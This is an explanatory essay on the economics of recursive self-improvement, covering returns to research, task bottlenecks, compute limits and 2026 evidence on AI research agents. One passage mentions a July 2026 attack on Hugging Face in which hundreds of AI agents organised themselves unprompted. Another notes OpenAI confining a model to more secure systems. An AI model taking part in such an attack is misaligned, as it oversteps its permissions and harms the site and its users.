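### Fast progress in a fading loop

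In the model, compute affects only k, the overall pace. More chips speed up progress at every level of A without changing p, so they can make a fading loop start very fast but can't turn it into an accelerating one.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every six months before automation multiplied the research workforce by a thousand. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate would jump about 32-fold. With β at 0.7, the growth rate would then start falling immediately, but it would take about three and a half years to return to its old value. Efficiency would by then have risen about thirty-million-fold.

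That figure is too large to take literally, since software might reach a ceiling first and λ might not hold for such a large workforce. But it shows how much a temporary speed-up differs from a self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought gives a milder example with r at 0.7 and no duplication. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

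### Adding up the feedback paths

In the standard model, a gain in efficiency affects further progress along two paths, by making the next idea harder to find and by increasing the supply of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues generalise this to any number of paths. They multiply the elasticities along each path, as they do for a single loop, and add the products to get the total elasticity of new progress (dA/dt) with respect to A. Growth slows if the total is below 1, is exponential at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1.

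In Jones's equation, the direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β, and the path through AI labour has an elasticity of 1 × λ. Their sum, p, is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for the fading loop above and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the accelerating one.

The rule also covers research that machines have only partly automated. If people still do enough of the work in the accelerating loop that 1 percent more AI labour adds only 0.5 percent to effective research labour, the path through AI contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the total drops to 0.85. AI still makes research faster, perhaps much faster, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. For it to do so with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, 1 percent more AI labour would have to add at least 0.8 percent to effective research labour. A higher r lowers this requirement, but a bottleneck can shrink the gain from each additional 1 percent of AI labour as that labour becomes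 plentiful.

Additional paths can push a fading loop over the threshold. More capable AI earns money, which buys compute, which runs more AI. Suppose that in the loop with a total of 0.8, a 1 percent rise in AI labour also raised the rate at which the developer adds new compute by 0.3 percent. Counting the AI labour that the new compute would itself provide, this path would add about 0.21. The total would then be just over 1, although software alone falls well short. Cunningham and colleagues handle such cases with a matrix of elasticities, since A is no longer the only quantity that builds up over time.

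Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth in a whole economy similarly becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, though these figures are subjective judgements. The two chip loops also need laboratories and factories, so even a strong one might accelerate for a long time before it became fast.

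### What the equation leaves out

The most serious omission is any gain in the intelligence of the artificial researchers. A stands for efficiency, so a rise in A only increases their number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests that it may be a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets numbers make up for ability. It implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. With compute and human labour fixed, self-sustaining acceleration then requires both to improve fast enough. If only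 efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

The omission could make the standard model underestimate or overestimate the strength of the loop. Chan and colleagues point out that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, more capable AI could add more to research than a head count implies. Suppose each doubling of A multiplied effective research labour by 2.8 instead of 2. In the fading loop, the path through AI labour would then contribute 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the total would be 1.05. But if each doubling of A multiplied research labour by only 1.6, the accelerating loop would fade. Nobody has measured this factor well. In addition, existing estimates of r mostly use the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute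 needed for inference.

The constant exponents are also an assumption. With λ constant, doubling a workforce of a thousand speeds up research by the same proportion as doubling a workforce of a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work can be split into useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then recombine. If λ in the accelerating loop fell from 0.5 to 0.35 as the workforce grew, p would drop from 1.1 to 0.95. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but a falling λ could delay it.

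Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as A rises. In their model, as in the smooth version, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. The randomness only makes the date uncertain. Uncertainty about the exponents matters more. If p might be barely above 1, the average waiting time for the explosion is infinite, even if we assume that one will happen.

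A different growth equation can change the outcome more deeply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers dA/dt = A log A, where the growth rate, log A, keeps rising and the elasticity, 1 + 1/log A, falls towards 1 but always stays above it. Even so, A never becomes infinite in finite time. An elasticity above 1 over the range observed so far is therefore some evidence for an explosion but can't establish one, because the outcome depends on how A grows at levels AI hasn't reached yet.

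Forethought defends a constant r as a reasonable approximation. If the problems in a field vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude and people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of cumulative effort should bring roughly the same proportional improvement. For decades, the costs of solar panels and transistors have similarly fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought also admits that assuming a constant r is one of the likelier ways for its analysis to go badly wrong.

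Even if the approximation is good now, it can't hold indefinitely. In the standard model, A rises without limit even when p is below 1, so these diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it. But with a fixed stock of chips, there must be some best possible software, and r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first systems that can do all of AI research. It also argues that the sooner such systems arrive, the more room for improvement will remain, and the more likely r will still be above 1.

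## Why research ideas get harder to find

The growth equation includes a term, β, for ideas getting harder to find, but not the cause. The simplest reason is that researchers make the easy and valuable discoveries first, and nobody can make the same discovery twice. In 2021 a Google-led team found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Models trained on a copy without duplicates needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Removing duplicates was an easy improvement, but a developer who has already done it gains nothing by doing it again.

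DeepMind made a bigger correction in 2022, after finding that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its Chinchilla model performed better than the earlier Gopher for about the same training compute, with a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and more than four times as much training text. Developers can make this correction only once, because shifting further towards smaller models would then make performance worse.

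Later discoveries also tend to require more knowledge and more trials. Newcomers must learn what earlier researchers found before they can add to it, and more experiments fail as the obvious candidates run out. In a simple model, each experiment tests a random idea, and only an idea better than all the earlier ones counts as an advance. The tenth experiment then has a 1 in 10 chance of producing an advance, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, researchers make one advance each time the total number of experiments grows about 2.7-fold.

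In this toy model, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, depends on how much each record improves efficiency. If every record doubles efficiency, r is about 0.7, and a loop in which AI runs all the experiments slows down. If every record quadruples efficiency, r is about 1.4 and the loop accelerates, even though records become rarer at the same rate. The value of r stays constant only if later records bring the same percentage gain as early ones.

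### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly research gets harder. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

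The research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level. For crops, the measure of progress is yield per acre. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, assuming that λ is 1 (no duplicated work). The last two columns follow from β.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Researchers needed after each doubling |
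|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as many |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as many |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | about 150 times as many |
| Corn, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 23 times as many |

Research productivity for new drugs fell by about 3.5 percent a year between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the amount of research. Productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year when they measured research by the number of publications, but by nearly 6 percent a year when they measured it by the number of clinical trials.

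Steady exponential progress in these fields therefore depended on a growing workforce. Jones's equation with β at 0.2 implies that if the chip research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight by then.

Chips are a poor argument against an intelligence explosion, even though they are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. To keep chips improving at the same pace, the number of researchers had to grow by only about 15 percent with each doubling of performance. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. Forethought cites similar estimates by Tom Davidson, with r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022,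 though both may be too high. Research productivity fell more slowly in the whole economy than in chips, yet the economy's r is far below 1. To tell whether a loop would accelerate, we need to know how much technology improved as research productivity fell, as well as the size of the fall.

Bloom and colleagues' work set off a long dispute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed the dispute and found considerable agreement about the data, which show that constant research effort has generally not produced constant percentage gains. Critics mainly question whether percentage gains are the right measure of research output. They are the right measure for the slowdown hypothesis, which is about the percentage growth rate.

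A more serious weakness in the data is that research effort and productivity rose so closely together that their separate effects are hard to estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the figures for US total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It found an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32, but the 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. A statistical test couldn't even rule out that extra researchers had no effect. The estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that this measure of research effort matters, though it would be strange to conclude that research is useless.

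### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent reductions in computing time, which gave them 255 observations. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the difference from the threshold of 1 is not statistically significant.

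A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55 percent divided by 23 percent, or 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut works when progress has settled at a pace that the growth in effort can sustain. A project that still has easy gains left can improve faster than that for years, which makes r look too high.

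For the other four domains, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, so they used a Bayesian method. They started with a very wide range of plausible values for r, then narrowed it using the growth in efficiency and in the number of authors publishing on the subject.

| Domain | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
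| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Efficiency in the reinforcement learning row means needing less experience, not less compute, to learn a task. SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, are the only domain whose whole range lies above 1. But their two-year doubling time is a rough inference from Moore's law and another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

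All four medians are above 1, but this is weaker evidence for acceleration than it seems. The median for computer vision is almost identical to the shortcut's result, 1.45, because a single average growth rate can't show whether progress was already slowing. If the shortcut overstated r for vision as much as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. Nobody knows whether it did, but the only domain with detailed data is also the only one where the estimate fell below 1.

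### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought starts from these estimates and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought warns that this figure is especially uncertain.

Forethought then adjusts its estimate of r upward twice. Estimates based on training efficiency leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and methods that make a finished model run faster. These gains multiply with those from better training, so Forethought thinks they might raise r by up to a factor of two. It thinks new capabilities could plausibly add another factor of two, since a model that can do something new may be worth much more than a cheaper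 version of an old one. With both adjustments, its best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

The last adjustment instead lowers Forethought's guess, to between 0.5 and 2. Compute grew throughout the period the estimates are based on, and researchers needed it for their experiments. It also let them work at new scales, where easy improvements were still available. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns might diminish faster.

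Forethought concludes from this that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and that an explosion driven by software alone is at least decently likely. The first claim is fair, but a range from half the threshold to twice the threshold gives little reason to favour either outcome. The estimate also depends heavily on adjustments that are judgements rather than measurements. If we applied only the reduction for fixed compute to the median for computer vision, r would be about 0.7.

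The adjustment for post-training gains may be too generous. It adds progress but leaves the growth rate of research effort unchanged, which is right only if effort on post-training grew no faster than effort on training. Post-training was a young field that expanded quickly, so effort on it probably grew faster. The capability adjustment has a stronger case because the standard model leaves out gains in ability, though the factor of two is still a guess.

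### Measuring effort and progress

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, show how much the result depends on the measure of research effort. When they used the number of papers on language models, the 90 percent range for r lay entirely above 1. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and its compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. With their two-thirds weight on compute, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

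Both measures leave out research that contributed to language models. Many language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to research on computer vision. A count of papers on language models leaves out this work, and OpenAI's staff numbers leave out university research that OpenAI used. Effort in universities probably grew more slowly than at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But a broader measure would also include many papers that contributed nothing to language models. Rapid progress can also attract effort as well as result from it, because researchers move into fields that already look promising.

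Measures of progress are no better. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5-fold a year for the main training of small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If effort grew 3.2-fold a year in each case, r would range from 0.35 to 2. These estimates measure different things, so they don't all contradict one another. But anyone predicting an explosion has to decide which kind of progress would increase the supply of AI researchers, and that choice can move r across the threshold.

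### Would machines face the same difficulty?

Even a precise historical value of r might not apply once machines do the research. Some past progress came from one-time corrections, such as removing duplicates, so supporters of a slowdown can reasonably expect r to fall as such gains run out. But every past discovery could be made only once, so whether r falls depends on whether new discoveries of similar size keep appearing.

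Sometimes a new approach opens up a fresh supply of ideas. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to judge positions. But the figures for the US economy include many new approaches and entire new industries, and research productivity there still fell by about 5 percent a year. New fields have helped keep growth going, but they haven't removed the need for more and more researchers.

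AI might, however, avoid one cause of the decline. A human researcher spends years learning what earlier researchers found, and the next person has to learn it again. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then run many copies with the same knowledge. If long training and narrow specialisation account for much of the decline in human research productivity, the difficulty of finding ideas may rise more slowly for AI than the historical β suggests. AI systems would still need more trials as good ideas became rarer. Existing estimates of β combine these causes, so we can't use them to work out how much of the difficulty would remain.

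## Research tasks that AI does not speed up

Even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever, the pace of research could still reach a limit, because AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI made 80 days of a 100-day project instant, the other 20 days would remain. The project would be five times faster, and further improvements to the automated part would make no difference.

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer can speed up a task only so much, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. As *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. With p at 0.8,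 a tenfold speed-up of the automated work makes the project 3.6 times faster, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 4.8 times faster. In the hundredfold case, the work AI doesn't help with takes up 96 percent of the project's time.

### Complements and substitutes

Researchers can often change the mix of tasks in a project, which Amdahl's rule assumes is fixed. If tests become cheaper to run, for instance, they can test fifty versions of an idea instead of working out beforehand which one is best. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1 percent. If coding becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to planning, and a lab responds by using 0.5 percent more coding for each unit of planning, σ is 0.5. Tasks are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

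If researchers divide their time as well as they can, the speed-up of the project in the example is

(0.8 s^(σ − 1) + 0.2)^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ at 0 this is Amdahl's rule, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes s^0.8.

| σ | Automated work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 250 | none |
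| 2 | 8.2 | 80 | 800 | none |

The fifth of the work that AI does not speed up limits the project's overall speedup only if the tasks are complements, and even then the limit might be 5-fold or 25-fold.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Cunningham and colleagues treat the paper as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. When tasks are complements, spending shifts away from what machines have made abundant, and growth then depends on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

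When tasks are complements, the self-improvement loop also weakens as it runs. In the row with σ at 0.5, speeding up the automated work by 1 percent initially speeds up the project by 0.8 percent. After the automated work has sped up a hundredfold, another 1 percent speeds up the project by only 0.29 percent. The accelerating loop with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5 needed at least 0.8 percent to sustain itself, so here it would start to fade immediately. A stronger loop would last longer, but the percentage keeps falling towards zero as long as people must still do some of the tasks. This is why Tadepalli requires AI to take on more tasks as well as become more efficient.

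Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but how researchers spend their time would be a clue. They would shift towards the tasks AI can't do if the tasks are complements, and towards the ones it can do if they are substitutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of their effort, which would put σ below 1.

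### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect come from the same problem inside a training system. In their model, the compute costs of two necessary components add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the components. Suppose the first component costs 1 unit of compute, the second costs 99, and AI can improve only the second.

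| Gain in second component | Cost of second component | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 100 | none |
| 10-fold | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 0.10 | 1.10 | 91-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 0.01 | 1.01 | 99-fold |

The first tenfold improvement helps almost as much as if it applied to the whole system, while the last has little effect. If the second component could improve only tenfold, the spurt would end at 9.2.

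Progress slows well before overall efficiency reaches its limit. If AI improves the second component through the accelerating loop above, the growth rate of overall efficiency peaks when that component is about seven times as efficient as at the start. The component's own growth rate keeps rising until its efficiency is about 25 times the starting level, so anyone who tracks only that component would notice the slowdown late.

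Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take far more to test. A spurt can still be very large. In this example, overall efficiency rises fiftyfold before the neglected component accounts for half the resources used. A new spurt could begin if AI then learned to improve that component too.

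### What AI research agents still lack

The main evidence on which research tasks remain difficult comes from a test that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character.

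The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. The human authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although the human team had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the team's eleven collaborators had expected the agents to do worse and get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

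The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, turned to arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents' AI reviewer identified many of the flaws the human graders later raised, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

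When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did find real data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably didn't decide the result, since the papers had such basic flaws. A bigger uncertainty is how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving a known measure, agents are much closer to automating it, and they have already beaten human baselines at tasks such as speeding up the training of small language models. Kirgis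 and colleagues also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI published data on the more ordinary tasks its researchers give to agents. The data come from a random 2 percent of conversations between January and July 2026. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. It doesn't name the models, which probably changed over those seven months.

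In a September 2026 analysis of these data, Naam calculates that agents succeeded without human intervention on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The success rate falls to 80 percent for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 percent of three-hour tasks in its coding tests. The two sets of tasks differ, but Naam thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

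The fifteen-minute figure is a poor measure of how useful the agents are, because any task in which a person stepped in counts as a failure. OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, but a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour job still saves most of a day. Researchers also started giving agents longer and more demanding tasks during the year, which could hide some of the agents' improvement. Full automation, however, depends on the unaided success rate, since no one would be there to step in.

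People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce. This may be partly OpenAI's choice. But Naam also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (units of text that models process) per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. We'd expect a gap like this if tasks are complements. The gap doesn't prove that they are, because an agent can use many tokens to do very little, and experiments also need chips.

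### More agents in parallel

If agents have limited ability, a lab could try using many more of them. Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that this will disappoint. He accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together without damaging the rest of the model. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Adding more agents also won't settle disputes inside a company over scarce computing power, and agents that run on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People also have to supervise the agents. Lambert points out that a researcher gains a lot from three or four, but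 few people could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day.

Lambert's March 2026 essay relies more on his experience of the field than on measurements. The point about supervision is also weaker if agents can organise themselves. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided up the work unprompted. OpenAI had begun training some models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other, so experiments on agents without such training may underestimate what large groups can do.

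In a second post from October 2026, Naam argues that adding agents, even well-organised ones, mainly helps a group finish many problems sooner rather than solve much harder ones. He reads the best available experiments as showing logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the previous one.

Logarithmic returns would stop almost any software loop from continuing to accelerate. Going from 1,000 artificial researchers to a million would only double the speed of research at a given level of difficulty. In the loop, efficiency would also have risen a thousandfold, and with β at 0.4, keeping up the old growth rate would take 16 times as much research speed. The growth rate would therefore fall to about an eighth of its old value. With λ at 0.5, as in the standard model, the growth rate would double.

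The evidence for such weak returns is thin, and Naam acknowledges that he would like more of it. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one part of a hidden flag and the group must name the country. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell, because larger groups reinforced rival answers. Groups that have to reach agreement by talking face this problem, but AI researchers can test many of their ideas, and a successful experiment can settle an argument that more discussion wouldn't. Naam also extrapolates his curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment.

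Naam's distinction between speed and depth doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement needs a steady supply of better algorithms, and speed can provide it as long as a single agent could find the next improvement given enough time. Extra agents stop helping if the remaining improvements require an insight that no copy of the model would ever reach. Tadepalli's example, that a crowd of first-year students can't replace one outstanding researcher, suggests that some problems require such insights, but nobody knows how many.

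In Epoch AI's report on parallelization constraints, Phil Trammell (2026) assumes that better tools for dividing and combining work can raise the number of researchers a field can usefully employ at once. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard model's conclusions still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers work on, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

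Trammell agrees with Lambert that copies of today's models think too much alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to change than brains.

### Taking over the remaining tasks

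The usual reply to these arguments is that the list of tasks AI can't do keeps getting shorter. Under Amdahl's law, a project can become at most 5 times faster if AI makes 80 percent of the work instant, 10 times faster at 90 percent and 20 times faster at 95 percent. Each time the remaining share halves, the maximum speed doubles. A lab that halved that share every year could therefore keep getting faster, although it would lose some of the gain as new ideas became harder to find.

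There is some evidence that this is happening even to judgement. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. At OpenAI, researchers now ask other teams for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced much worse papers than the ones the authors rejected, so more reasoning reduces at least some of the weaknesses. None of this shows that the last few tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

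Labs can also reorganise around a scarce step. Senior researchers can stop writing code and spend all their time choosing between ideas, or a lab can replace some of that judgement with more experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted a model called Astra to more secure research systems. Computing power for certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but greater use of other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI quickly found other uses for its chips, though the figures don't show whether those uses were as valuable. Reorganising around scarce judgement could bring a large gain, but a lab can't repeat it once senior researchers spend all their time on judgement.

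The best evidence against any lasting limit on AI's problem-solving comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Naam objects that we can't tell from the number of agents what the additional ones contributed. The objection is fair, since we don't know whether 100 agents could have solved the problem in a longer run. But the result makes it hard to argue that AI can't solve deep problems. Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, doubts that the limits of large groups of agents matter much while individual models keep improving so quickly.

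The Navier–Stokes result is less informative about whether AI can choose a good research question or decide what evidence would answer it, because mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and a proof is either valid or not. Some AI research has similarly clear tests, such as whether a new training method reaches a given accuracy with less compute, so we should expect the fastest progress there. Cunningham and colleagues add that such narrow progress could spill over into other areas, for example if an agent working on benchmarks discovered how to make models learn from far less data.

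AI reviewers might make even open-ended work checkable. If they can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues see this possibility in their results, but both papers their agents produced were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

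## Compute and data that software cannot supply

An AI system that could do every task in AI research would still need chips. In the self-improvement loop, developers use compute to run experiments, train new models, and run the finished models that act as researchers. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so compute used by agents isn't available for experiments at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

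Better software lets a company run more artificial researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. If half of it went to experiments, 2,000 human researchers would have 425 chips each. A million artificial researchers would have less than one each, and most would spend their time waiting for results.

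In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson states the resulting objection before arguing against it. Abundant researchers can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, the pace of research depends on the number of experiments. Since ideas get harder to find, each discovery takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down. The path through AI labour then contributes nothing in the growth equation. Without it, the total elasticity of the accelerating loop with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5 falls from 1.1 to 0.6.

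### Can researchers replace experiments?

The answer depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, training compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

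The first version counts compute directly and estimates σ at 2.58, so researchers and compute can easily replace each other. The second counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs and estimates σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because a unit of compute got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Companies kept training larger models, so an experiment at a tenth of the largest scale grew too. In the first version, companies bought much more compute as its price fell. In the second, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies didn't noticeably shift from experiments to researchers. Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models,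 which Chan and colleagues still call unclear.

Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate measures little more than whether staff numbers moved with prices, after an allowance for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

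In their model, if σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires r above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could set one off. At exactly 1, scarce compute weakens the loop without capping it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. With σ at 1, AI labour would then have only a third of its usual effect, and r would have to exceed 3. All their estimates of r are below 3.

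### Speed limits on fixed chips

Like tasks that only people can do, a σ below 1 limits the speed of research with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson calculates this limit assuming that researchers and compute matter equally at the start. The last column shows how the limit changes if compute counts for two thirds.

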